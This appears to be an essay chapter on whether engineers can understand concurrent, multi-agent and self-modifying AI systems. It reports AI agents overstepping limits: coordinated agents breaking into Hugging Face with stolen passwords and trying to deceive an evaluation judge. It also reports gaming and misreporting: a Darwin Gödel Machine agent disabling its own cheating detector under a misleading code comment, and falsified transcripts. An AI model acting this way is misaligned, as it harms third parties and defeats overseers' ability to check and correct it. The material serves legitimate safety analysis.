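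Isolation is the simplest way to do this. If no process can touch another's data, their steps can mix in any order without consequence. Processes that have to cooperate can send messages instead of sharing memory. In one such design, the Kahn process network, messages wait in a queue until the receiver is ready. A process that needs a message must wait for it. It can't check the queue and move on to other work if the queue is empty. Timing therefore can't influence what a process does, and every interleaving produces the same output. Where the order itself matters, a scheduler can enforce a fixed order, for example by always taking inputs from the same sources in the same sequence, so that a fault that appears once will appear again.

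These designs work in demanding settings. Engineers have used Lustre, a language in which processes advance in step, to write highly concurrent software for aircraft controls. Google processed huge data sets with a standard pattern. Experts wrote the concurrent part once, and other programmers supplied only the pieces that ran inside it. In Lee's diagrams of the listener program, anyone can rule out deadlock by checking that the connections never form a loop.

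Designers have to choose the alternatives to threads, though, and Lee admitted that these had existed for a long time without replacing threads because, he thought, programmers were reluctant to give up familiar languages. He also predicted that if programmers used threads more heavily on the new processors with several cores, computers would become "nearly unusable". Such processors are now standard and computers remain usable, so either programmers ruled out the bad orders better than he expected or the bad orders turned up less often. His account of why threads are hard has held up better than his forecast. The sceptic of 2014, who imagined millions of threads running different code and all interacting, described roughly what Lee warned against. Nobody has to build that system, although a system that modified itself might gradually come to resemble it.

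### Groups of language-model agents

Groups of language-model agents resemble the designs Lee recommended, in that each agent usually works from its own text and communicates by sending messages, but they normally don't meet the condition for a Kahn network's guarantee. That condition requires each process to give the same output whenever it receives the same messages. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, and the agent that receives them has to interpret them, so one fixed order of steps can lead to many different runs.

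Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied how groups of agents fail. They collected records of runs from seven software frameworks for building such groups, analysed some by hand, and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. A language model then labelled a larger set. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the resulting classification, MAST, covers 1,642 records and divides the failures into three categories. Some come from the system's design, such as an agent that disobeys its instructions or a group with no rule for when to stop. Others arise between agents, when one ignores what another has told it or fails to ask for clarification. In the rest, nobody checks the result properly. An earlier count of a little over 200 records, quoted in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), put the shares at 42%, 37% and 21%, respectively.

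A single agent can also disobey instructions or skip a check, so only the middle group of failures, a little over a third, comes directly from having several agents. Engineers can sometimes see design problems before running anything. Both points make the picture more hopeful than the sceptic's. However, the shares only describe how failures divide up and don't measure how often groups of agents fail.

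Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), thought better models would not solve the problem, because "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if they are badly organised. The comparison with human organisations is apt, but the models they were writing about have since improved a great deal, and we would need a new count of failures with current models to see which remain.

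*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines teams in which each agent keeps its own private information. Several of MAST's failures, such as losing the shared history of a conversation, can't happen in these teams because nothing is shared. But new failures appear, including one the paper calls "undiscovered capability", and some familiar ones get worse, such as agents distorting the scope of a task.

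People may still be able to predict which kind of failure to expect. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three failures in an experiment with groups of agents that estimated probabilities. When agents criticised one another's answers, the pressure to agree suppressed a minority view that was right. When they worked in a line, later agents passed on a confident figure without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. When they had to reach a consensus, they settled near the midpoint. The researchers thought it feasible, at the level of detail they had studied, to predict a group's most likely failures from its set-up alone. This is a modest kind of understanding, since a designer would know what to look out for but not which run will fail.

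Even that depends on someone having decided how the group is organised. In adaptive systems, training determines which agents communicate with each other. The same method can produce different arrangements depending on its training data and chance, so *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) trained and tested each system three times. An engineer who wants to predict how such a group will fail has to examine the arrangement that training produced, and do so again after any further training.

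### Finding the agent at fault

When a group of agents fails, someone has to find out where the failure began. The agent that delivers a wrong answer may have reasoned well from a mistake another agent made twenty messages earlier. Sometimes no agent made a mistake, because agents that each work as designed can still produce a bad result together.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, measured how well language models can identify which agent caused a failure and at which step. They collected logs of failed runs from 127 groups of agents and labelled each failure with the agent responsible and the decisive step at which the run went wrong. The best of the three automatic methods they tried identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, among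 the strongest reasoning models of the time, also did not perform well enough for practical use.

An engineer can't do much with a tool that finds the right step one time in seven. These results are from the first half of 2025, however, and several groups have since worked on better methods, which *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) surveys. One method trains a small model to diagnose failures, using examples whose answers the researchers know because they planted the errors themselves or reran the task with a step changed. Earlier methods mostly gave the diagnostic model only the log. The survey proposes also telling it which agents can send messages to which, which should help it find the fault.

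Rerunning a task with one step changed is the most convincing of these techniques because it tests whether the step mattered, but it is also the one that concurrency undermines most. The second run may also differ from the first in timing and in the model's random choices, so a different outcome may have nothing to do with the changed step. A researcher can deal with this by repeating both versions many times, at least for a short task and a handful of agents.

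### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a far larger group of agents formed without anyone intending it, giving investigators a chance to find out how much people can learn after the fact. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. An estimated 30 to 40% of the exercises are impossible because the specified flaw doesn't lead to the string. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone.

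But all of them installed software from the same internal repository, and an agent could see signs that others were using it. On the evening of 8 July, one agent that was stuck on an impossible task left a message there asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the repository as a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

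*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They report that within hours of the first message, the agents found a way to generate the right string for any exercise. But the agents believed, from a paper about ExploitGym, that an automatic judge would read the record of their work and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to deceive the judge, and some took risks that were likely to make them fail their own task so that the others could learn something.

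On 10 July one agent found working passwords for Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models and data. The agents aimed to find records of other ExploitGym runs there and learn more about the judge from them. By the afternoon of 11 July most of the agents on the board were helping to break into Hugging Face's systems, and about 700 eventually took part. OpenAI had not set up any such judge, and the agents could have passed by handing in their strings on the first evening.

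OpenAI had isolated its agents from one another, the remedy that makes concurrency tractable, but the isolation failed because the agents still shared a software repository. Isolation between processes holds only if designers know everything the processes share. The repository was there to deliver software, and its makers hadn't designed it to keep users from communicating. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that agents had already left one another notes there during training runs in May. In early July, their heavy use of the repository caused an outage. OpenAI investigated and rebuilt it, but ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* adds that the company had not yet grasped the scale of the activity. OpenAI later conceded that early signs could have prompted a faster response.

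The groups of agents that engineers deliberately built in 2025 often failed because their members ignored one another. The agents of July 2026 made up their own words for claiming a job, pausing and vetoing, and one sent out hundreds of assignments. They also duplicated work and quarrelled, and they spent most of their effort looking for a general way to deceive the judge, which they never found. Still, a designer who counts on agents cooperating badly is relying on a weakness that seems to be going away.

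### Six days with the records

OpenAI invited the investigators to its offices for six days, over three visits in late July and August. It gave them the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and chain of thought. The message board had 1.2 million entries because the agents had cut their files into small pieces. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even if each had only one million, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than thirty working years to read them all.

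So the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, and estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident, while the rest of the agents in the incident ran on an internal research model. The analysis came to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators checked what they could by hand. They call the agents they used "often unreliable", and think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of their errors, but say the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" without them in the time available.

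The investigators' best evidence of how complete their records were comes from 100 messages they picked at random from the board. They had an analysis agent look for the author of each. It traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them and six to an agent that had probably sent them, and failed with one. From this they concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. The result shows that people can measure how much of a large event they have on record by checking a sample the system can't predict, much the same method that the defender of inspection proposed in 2014. It doesn't show that the problem Zhang and colleagues posed has been solved, because naming the author of a message is much easier than naming the agent that caused a failure.

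The defender's opponent had asked what a complete trace would be for so many threads out of step with one another. In this case, the investigators had to reconstruct one afterwards. The transcripts gave rough times for each agent's start and finish but none for the actions in between, so they didn't show which agent had acted first. The investigators collected the moments when an agent happened to see a clock and estimated the times between them. When they hid a known time and estimated it from its neighbours, the typical error was about 12 seconds, and the worst was about nine hours, in a stretch with few clock readings. These estimates are good enough to describe how a week unfolded, but not to determine which of two agents first had an idea that both posted within the same minute.

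They could also learn a good deal about the agents' motives, because the agents wrote so much down. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack took hold, over 90% soon joined it, and their reasoning shows that they knew it was not allowed. A search for agents that tried to warn a human found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

### What the investigators misread

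The investigators' understanding changed a great deal between the first visit and the third. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had picked, and worked with about 285 for most of the first two visits. By tracing messages, they found that this collection was missing much of the activity, and OpenAI's own check estimated that it covered roughly 30%. If they had written their account after two days, as originally planned, they would have based it on that minority of the evidence. They warned of this in their early drafts, which helped them get the rest.

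The investigators misread some basic things. "PHASEONE" appeared all over the board, and they took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually the one that had given out hundreds of assignments. Until then they hadn't been sure that names on the board referred to particular agents. The agents also used a private vocabulary, such as "poisoned" for an agent that had seen its string too early. In an interview reported in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Cotra said that the team learned only on the last day about the complex way the agents had organised themselves. The agents' motive had also looked different from outside. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that its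 agents had broken in to steal solutions to the exercises.

The analysis agents added errors. One made an early chart that was missing a large amount of data, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. More worryingly, the analysis agents tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One reported that an agent had used stolen passwords to submit a malicious change under an innocent description, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk told reporters that the main trouble with the AI analysis was that "it was very credulous".

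This matters for explanations that one AI system writes about another. Random errors would make some anecdotes too harsh and others too kind, and might roughly cancel out. But a reader that sympathises with its subject makes the whole account too kind, and a larger sample doesn't help. The investigators also said they couldn't rule out deliberate deception by GPT-5.6 Sol, since agents running on that model had just spent days cooperating with others in work they knew was forbidden. They found no case of it, but doubted they would have noticed one.

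On their last visit, the investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined. As far as the investigators could tell, this happened in small tests.

### What stayed unknown

Some basic facts about the week are still unknown. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the ones directing the attack. The investigators suspect that something outside the agents shut them down, but they don't know what, or whether the agents would otherwise have got what they wanted. They also couldn't discover why some agents believed that Hugging Face's computers might be running their exercises, and they couldn't interpret some phrases in the agents' reasoning at all.

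OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the agents went on to compromise more of its own systems after that. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told reporters that the part outsiders examined was "arguably not even the most important". OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published account. The investigators say they stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that they considered how a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgements.

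The largest question the investigators left open is why the agents behaved as they did. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in some circumstances, which could explain why so many followed requests from strangers on a message board. The investigators didn't look into this because the agreed scope excluded the models' training. They therefore know in some detail what the agents did and what reasons the agents wrote down, but much less about what inclined them to act that way.

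The kinds of experiments researchers run on a single model might have helped, but the investigators had no access to the internal model, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted after the incident. METR has since called for outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. That would help show what such a model is inclined to do, but rerunning the whole week would be harder. Five hours before the famous message board began, other agents had started one elsewhere in the same repository, but it never caught on. Nobody knows whether the attack would have happened if that earlier board had caught on, or if the agent that asked for ideas on the evening of 8 July had been given an exercise it could solve.

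## What does self-modification take away from the designers?

A self-modifying system can change while engineers study it, so they can't make the usual assumption that it will be the same system when they finish. How much its designers lose depends on whether it has changed the text the model reads, the program around the model, the model's weights, or everything at once by building a successor.

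### Four things that can change

The mildest form of self-modification is a change to an agent's memory or prompts. Many agents keep notes from one task to the next, and some rewrite their own standing instructions. People can compare the old and new versions of this text, and what engineers knew about the program and the weights still holds. Their predictions of the agent's behavior may fail, however, because a language model can treat a sentence in its notes as an instruction. The text may also be hard to interpret, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found with the agents' private vocabulary.

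People disagree about what counts as self-modification. In 2013, a reader commenting on Yudkowsky's forum post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* remarked that any agent that takes in information about the world is modifying itself all the time. Others tried to explain why a calculator doesn't count. One said that a calculator stores new numbers but never acquires new rules for handling them. Another pointed out that a general-purpose computer also has fixed rules, and they allow it to read in a new program and run it. A language model is similar in that its weights stay fixed while it reads, but what it reads can change its behaviour a great deal.

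A change to tools or code leaves a better record. Programmers keep every version of a program, with each added and deleted line, and a self-modifying agent can do the same. If the program consists of parts with few connections, what engineers knew about the unchanged parts usually stays true. The exception is a system that can alter how the computer interprets its code, an ability called reflection. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, recalls a family of research languages that had this ability and that nobody managed to reason about. The computer scientist Mitchell Wand showed why in one setting. With full access of this kind, programmers can't treat two pieces of code as interchangeable unless they differ only in the names of their variables. An engineer can therefore read a line that nobody has touched for years and be wrong about what it does now, which is a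 more extreme form of Lee's complaint about threads.

Training changes most of a model's weights at once. A company can keep the old and new weights, the training data and the training code, so in a sense the record is complete, but nobody learns much by comparing two lists of billions of numbers. Researchers' methods carry over to the new model better than their findings do. The tables behind the Jacobian lens, for example, come from one model. Researchers have to calculate new tables and repeat experiments such as replacing "spider" with "ant" before they can say the new model reaches its answers in the same way.

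A system that builds a successor may choose the successor's training data, training method and network architecture. The designers still know what they specified and general facts about networks of that kind. For the rest, they depend on what the building system wrote down. Its reasons for a choice may appear only in its chain of thought, which can leave steps out.

In *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2008), the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman thought an intelligent machine would need to change itself in some such way. He complained that some researchers define an architecture as fixed, which rules out the development that goes on in people for years. In his own sketch of a human-like mind, he noted that the architecture "grows itself". His reason was that designers can't anticipate every situation, and a single mechanism meant to cope with all of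 them becomes very complicated. He preferred to add a second mechanism that monitors the first, alters it when it does badly, and writes a new module when none of the existing ones suits the task.

Sloman's group had software in which rules stored in memory determined what a system did. One rule could edit another, so a running system could in principle extend its own architecture. Sloman reported that only his student Catriona Kennedy had so far tried this in experiments.

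### Changing only what can be proved

The strictest remedy is to forbid any change that the system hasn't first proved to be an improvement. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a system on this principle and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. It starts with a program that deals with the world, perhaps badly, and another that searches for proofs. The designers also supply axioms, statements that the machine may take for granted. These describe its hardware, its own starting code, what the designers know about its surroundings, and what counts as success. Success, or utility, is typically the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

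$$u(s,\mathrm{Env})=E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\;\middle|\;s,\mathrm{Env}\right]$$

Here *s* is the machine's current state, Env is the state of its surroundings, *r*(τ) is the reward at step τ, *t* is the present step, and *T* is the last. *E* is an average over possible futures, weighted by how likely each is.

The search program tries out rewrites together with possible proofs, looking for a proof that making a particular rewrite now leads to higher utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace anything, including the search program. Schmidhuber showed that the machine doesn't simply make the first small improvement it finds, because leaving the code alone means continuing to search, and the utility of doing so already includes any better rewrite the search might find later.

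After a Gödel machine has rewritten itself a few times, its designers might not recognise its code, so they would lose mechanistic understanding as quickly as anyone. They would still have a proof that each change was worth making, if their axioms are true. Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine has to ignore improvements it can't prove. Some can't be proved from its axioms, and others have proofs that it couldn't find with the time and memory available. The designers also have to describe the machine's surroundings correctly in formal language, which is reasonable to ask for a computer chip but very hard for an office.

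### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

A machine that replaces its own search program has to judge a new version that will also act on proofs. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this situation in the 2013 paper that Yudkowsky's post introduced. They modelled self-modification as one agent approving the construction of a very similar agent with the same goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The difficulty arises in five steps.

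1. A parent agent takes an action only after proving, in a formal system *T*, that the action will achieve its goal.
2. It considers building a child that follows the same rule. The child will know more, so the parent can't work out in advance what the child will do.
3. The parent does know that, whatever the child does, the child will first have found a proof in *T* that the action achieves the goal.
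4. To conclude that the goal will be achieved, the parent needs a further principle: if *T* proves that an action achieves the goal, then the action really does achieve it. Since the parent acts only on proofs, it has to prove this principle in *T*.
5. *T* can't prove the principle in general.

The last step follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Writing □φ for "*T* proves φ", it says

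$$\text{if}\quad T\vdash(\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi)\quad\text{then}\quad T\vdash\varphi$$

In words, if *T* can prove the statement "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true," then *T* can prove φ. This follows from Gödel's theorem that no consistent system able to do arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves the statement, and add to *T* the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged system can prove that *T* doesn't prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true. But if *T* doesn't prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to *T* causes no contradiction. So the enlarged system proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem means it is inconsistent. Since adding "φ is false" to *T* causes a contradiction, *T* proves φ.

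*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can establish that its own proofs are reliable only on questions it can already answer. The parent can therefore vouch for the child only by proving for itself that each of the child's actions achieves the goal, which is the work the child was meant to save it.

A parent agent can vouch in general for a child that uses a weaker system. If the parent's system, *T*, has an axiom saying that everything provable in some smaller system is true, the parent can trust a child that uses the smaller system. But that child can trust only a grandchild whose system is smaller still. If the designers stack up fifty such axioms, this trust can extend for fifty generations. Each generation then uses a weaker system than the last, even though successors are supposed to become more capable.

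The obstacle applies to a system judging another whose axioms are as strong as its own. A person who accepts stronger axioms than *T*'s can vouch for *T*, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving a specific fact about a specific change.

### What later work solved

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle for agents that reason by strict logic, but they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. They left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent prove theorems for the first but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on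 the wider problem of how an agent can reason reliably about more capable versions of itself.

The obstacle also extends beyond machines that act on proofs. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard logics of knowledge and belief, on which most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy depend, become inconsistent once an agent can reason about itself in this way. The paper presents two replacements that avoid the problem and still give a defensible account of how people know and believe things.

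It may be a mistake to demand a proof of trustworthiness. Mathematicians rely on proofs without having proved that proofs are reliable. The forum post *escaping the loebian obstacle* proposes giving an agent a similar belief that proofs are reliable, held outside its logic, so that it can accept a proof from any source, including a more powerful subordinate. A reader replied that this just creates a new system, which believes in the old one but not in itself. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a different kind of reasoner, which weighs arguments that fall short of proof and revises its estimates when it meets better ones. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to such a reasoner, and the paper calls it plausible that one could trust itself, though this is still a conjecture.

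There has been some progress on agents that use probabilities. Daily Alignment's *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* builds on a 2025 theorem that assumes an agent already knows which action its later self will judge best, and relaxes that assumption. If the agent's error never exceeds some small amount, the advantage it sees in any self-modification over carrying on will be no larger than that amount. Keeping the error that small is still a lot to ask of an agent whose successor is supposed to find actions it couldn't have found itself.

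In 2013 a commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* argued that there were so many possible designs for an AI that work on one of them would probably prove irrelevant. Yudkowsky agreed that the paper was very far from how a realistic AI would work. But he thought that someone who couldn't say how to play perfect chess even with unlimited computing power must be confused about chess, and that the same might be true of self-modification. So far the commenter has been right about the design. Today's self-modifying agents make a change and see whether it works instead of acting on proofs, so Löb's theorem doesn't limit them.

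### Replacing proof with tests

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept Schmidhuber's aim but dropped his requirement for proof. They argued that for most changes to an AI system, nobody can prove in practice that the change will help. A new tool for running tests, for example, may help one agent but confuse another, depending on how each agent's model was trained.

Their system starts with a single coding agent that has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. In each round the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a set of programming tasks, proposes one new feature, and writes it into its code to produce a child. The child then tries ten tasks. If it can no longer edit code, the system discards it. Otherwise the child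 enters the archive, even if it is worse than its parent, and the more promising children are tested further, on up to 200 tasks. The agents modify only their tools and code, and the language model inside them never changes.

After 80 rounds, or about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The first agent did about equally well on both, so the 50 tasks were not easier. The highest scorer among dozens of agents is likely to have had some luck, which probably explains much of the gap.

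The gains were still real. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, though the search hadn't used those tasks. It also beat the first agent when the researchers replaced its model, by 59.5% to 19% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 33% to 23% with OpenAI's o3-mini. The same changes to the code therefore added about forty points with one model and ten with the other, a difference that someone who understood every line couldn't have worked out from the code.

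The individual changes were often easy to understand. The original editing tool could only overwrite a whole file. Agent 24 in the archive had a tool that replaced one passage of text and refused to do so if the passage was missing or appeared more than once. Any programmer can see why that helps, and many later agents descended from Agent 24. But the line that led to the best agent included two agents that scored worse than their parents. A rule of accepting only improvements would have ended that line.

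The system also cheated. The researchers had noticed that when Claude had to read a very long record of its work, it sometimes wrote out the results of a tool, including passing tests, without having run anything. They asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix this. Whenever an agent really used a tool, its code added special markers to the record, and if the model's own text contained those markers, a scoring program counted a faked tool call. Over 150 rounds, agent 96 reached 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means. Agent 114 got a perfect 2 after only two changes in its line of descent, but it did so by removing the code that added the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The faking continued, and the scoring program could no longer detect it.

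The researchers had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see them. They could trace agent 114's score to a single edit, which is an argument for keeping good records. But a comment in the new code described the change as recording tool calls in a structured format, so a reviewer in a hurry could easily have mistaken it for tidying up.

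Zhang and colleagues prevented the agents from changing one part of the system, the program that keeps the archive and picks the parents. Later designers have been less cautious. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a 2026 system whose procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. Live-SWE-Agent, included in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), alters its own tools while working on a task, so a person has little chance to review a change before the agent uses it.

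The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent which scores higher on programming tasks will also be better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a 2026 conference paper by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, describes another successor and found a mismatch between the two abilities. Its system judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. So even for the narrow purpose of building better programmers, an agent's current test score was a poor guide to how good its descendants would be.

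### How small risks add up

Suppose each accepted change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hiding a serious fault. The figure is only an illustration, but it shows how quickly the risk grows. If the changes are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* changes hides such a fault is

$$1-(1-0.001)^n$$

If each change independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a fault, the chance of at least one fault is about 10% after 100 changes, 50% after 693, and 95% after 3,000. Keeping that chance below 1% over 1,000 changes would require cutting the risk per change about a hundredfold, to 1 in 100,000.

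Faults are independent if finding one in a change doesn't affect the chance that other changes have them, but this is often not the case. Faults that share a cause occur less often but in larger numbers. Suppose one reviewer approves every change, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that she has a blind spot that lets a serious fault through every time. Each change is as risky as before, but the chance of at least one fault in 693 changes is still 1 in 1,000, and if one change has a fault, all 693 do.

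Yudkowsky wrote in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* that the purpose of proofs was to avoid a fresh, independent chance of catastrophe with each modification, not to provide a feeling of absolute safety. If the axioms are true, the thousandth proof is as safe as the first, so the designers take one large gamble on the axioms instead of a thousand small ones. For the same reason, he thought designers should not use an average score on test problems to approve changes that could be catastrophic, such as changes to the code that represents a system's goals.

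The formula also leaves out repair and damage to the checks. Engineers find and remove faults, so the number still present may be much smaller than the number introduced. Agent 114 had disabled the detector that would have caught the next agent's faked tool calls, and any agent descended from it would have inherited a perfect score. Such a fault can let many others follow, though it doesn't make the first one occur sooner.

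### Code that arrives faster than people can read it

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced roughly six new agents a day, a manageable number to read. Companies now accept changes much faster than that. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged into its programs in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Some of that work goes into future versions of Claude, so it is relevant to the fourth kind of self-modification, building a successor.

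Both figures are Anthropic's own, and the company used its own models to produce the ratings for the second. They also don't show how much of the work people understand. Employees may have read every line that Claude wrote, and programmers have always merged colleagues' code that few others had read. But writing code now takes less time relative to reading it.

If the figures are right, Jarred Sumner's AI-driven port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, covered 535,496 lines in 11 days. A careful reviewer might read 200 to 400 lines an hour. At the faster rate, reading all the lines once would take about 1,340 hours, or 167 eight-hour days, and at the slower rate about twice that. To finish in the same 11 days, a team would need 15 to 30 people who did nothing but read. Reading each line once would still leave them far from knowing how the lines work together.

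A port, which moves an existing program into a new form, is a favourable case because engineers can run both versions and compare the results. They can find many of the mistakes this way without reading everything. They can't do this when an agent adds something new, because no earlier version shows the right result.

### Small changes, fixed rules and a way back

Engineers respond to these problems with the methods they already use for large human-written programs. They review each change while it is small instead of rereading the whole program, keep certain properties fixed whatever else changes, and save old versions so that they can go back.

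The Darwin Gödel Machine is good evidence that small changes make a self-modifying agent easier to understand. Its researchers could read each modification, trace any agent's lineage, and show exactly where agent 114 had cheated. But splitting half a million lines into pieces of fifty doesn't reduce the amount to read. Someone who reads one piece at a time can also approve every piece and still lose track of the whole program, unless it has clear divisions that the changes preserve.

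Fixed properties, which programmers call invariants, are more promising because they still hold as changes accumulate. Amin describes a system in which anyone, including a language model, may propose any change to the rules by which a program runs, but must supply a proof with it. A small program called the gate checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the proposer. In her example, the gate admits a change only if everything that worked before gives the same result afterwards. It accepted a proposal that gave a meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so that "(2 3 4)" now multiplies the three numbers and gives 24, while "(+ 1 2)" still gives 3. It rejected another that would have doubled every numerical result, since no valid proof could exist.

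After a million such changes, engineers might have no idea what the system had become, but they would know that the original programs still worked as before. Self-modification can't take away this small piece of understanding, as long as the gate is sound. However, a rule that protects every old result also protects the wrong ones, so the system could never correct an old mistake unless someone changed the rule. Amin allows such a change if it passes through another gate one level up. She demonstrated the idea on a small interpreter, and lists as an open question which kinds of system and gate can't be combined.

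A fixed gate also avoids Löb's obstacle, because the system never has to approve a replacement for the part that judges it. A commenter on the forum post *seeking collaborators* preferred avoiding the obstacle to solving it, and suggested assuming a "fixed meta level" in the learning process while leaving the rest general enough to become very powerful. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggested an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. Hyperagents takes the opposite approach, which suggests that builders will be tempted to make the fixed part modifiable if that improves performance. One of the 2013 commenters expected this tension, writing that restrictions that keep an AI from breaking itself might also keep it from being really smart.

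Nobody has a checkable proof of the invariants people care about most, such as honesty. In *Ethics for Machines*, J. Storrs Hall hoped that some would persist on their own. He argued that people need to find traits that will survive as AI systems evolve, and start the systems off with good versions of them. One of his candidates was planning far ahead. Among other intelligent minds, a system with this trait has a reason to be honest, because it will see that cheating tends to hurt it later. This may well be true among systems that watch one another closely. The incentive gives much less protection where cheating is unlikely to be discovered, and it is easy to hide in fast code changes that nobody reads.

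Restoring an earlier version is the oldest of the three remedies in this kind of system. Kennedy, working with Sloman, used several monitors that checked a main program and one another for signs of an intruder. When a monitor found a damaged module, it restored the original code, so an attacker had to disable all the monitors at once to escape notice. This method works only when the original code is known to be correct and any change to it is known to be damage. In a self-improving system, improvements also change the original code, so the monitors would need a way to tell which changes people want.

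The archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine lets designers return to any earlier agent, but someone has to notice the fault first. The deadlock in Lee's program took four years to appear. By then, reverting to a version without the faulty code would have meant throwing away four years of work that depended on it. An agent may also have sent messages or changed other people's systems in the meantime, and restoring its old code does not undo those actions.

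## Can a system be checked without being understood?

Engineers can restore an earlier version only after someone notices a fault, but people can sometimes notice one without understanding the system. Anyone can confirm in a minute that a completed sudoku is right by looking for repeated digits, without knowing how someone solved it. Checking is therefore a third option beside understanding a system and trusting it. It requires an exactly stated property and a test for that property that is much simpler than the system. Many of the things people want from an AI agent have no exact statement and no simple test.

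### A limit on every checker

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no method can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether the program has a given property, such as printing the word "done" at some point. His theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it concerns what a program does rather than how its text is written.

The proof relies on Turing's earlier result that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Suppose a method could tell whether any given program ever prints "done". To find out whether some other program finishes, we could wrap it in a new program that runs it with its output hidden and then prints "done". The new program prints the word only if the original finishes, so the method would also tell us whether any program finishes, which Turing showed is impossible. Much the same argument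 works for any other property of behaviour.

Rice ruled out only a method that answers correctly about every program. An engineer usually needs an answer about one program, and can write that program so that the answer is easy to find. For example, a program that only counts from 1 to 100 will certainly stop. A checker can also leave some cases undecided. Some programming languages come with a checker that rejects any program it can't show to be free of certain faults, so it also rejects some harmless ones. Amin's gate similarly avoids the problem by accepting a change only if it comes with a valid proof, which the proposer has to find.

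### Visiting every state

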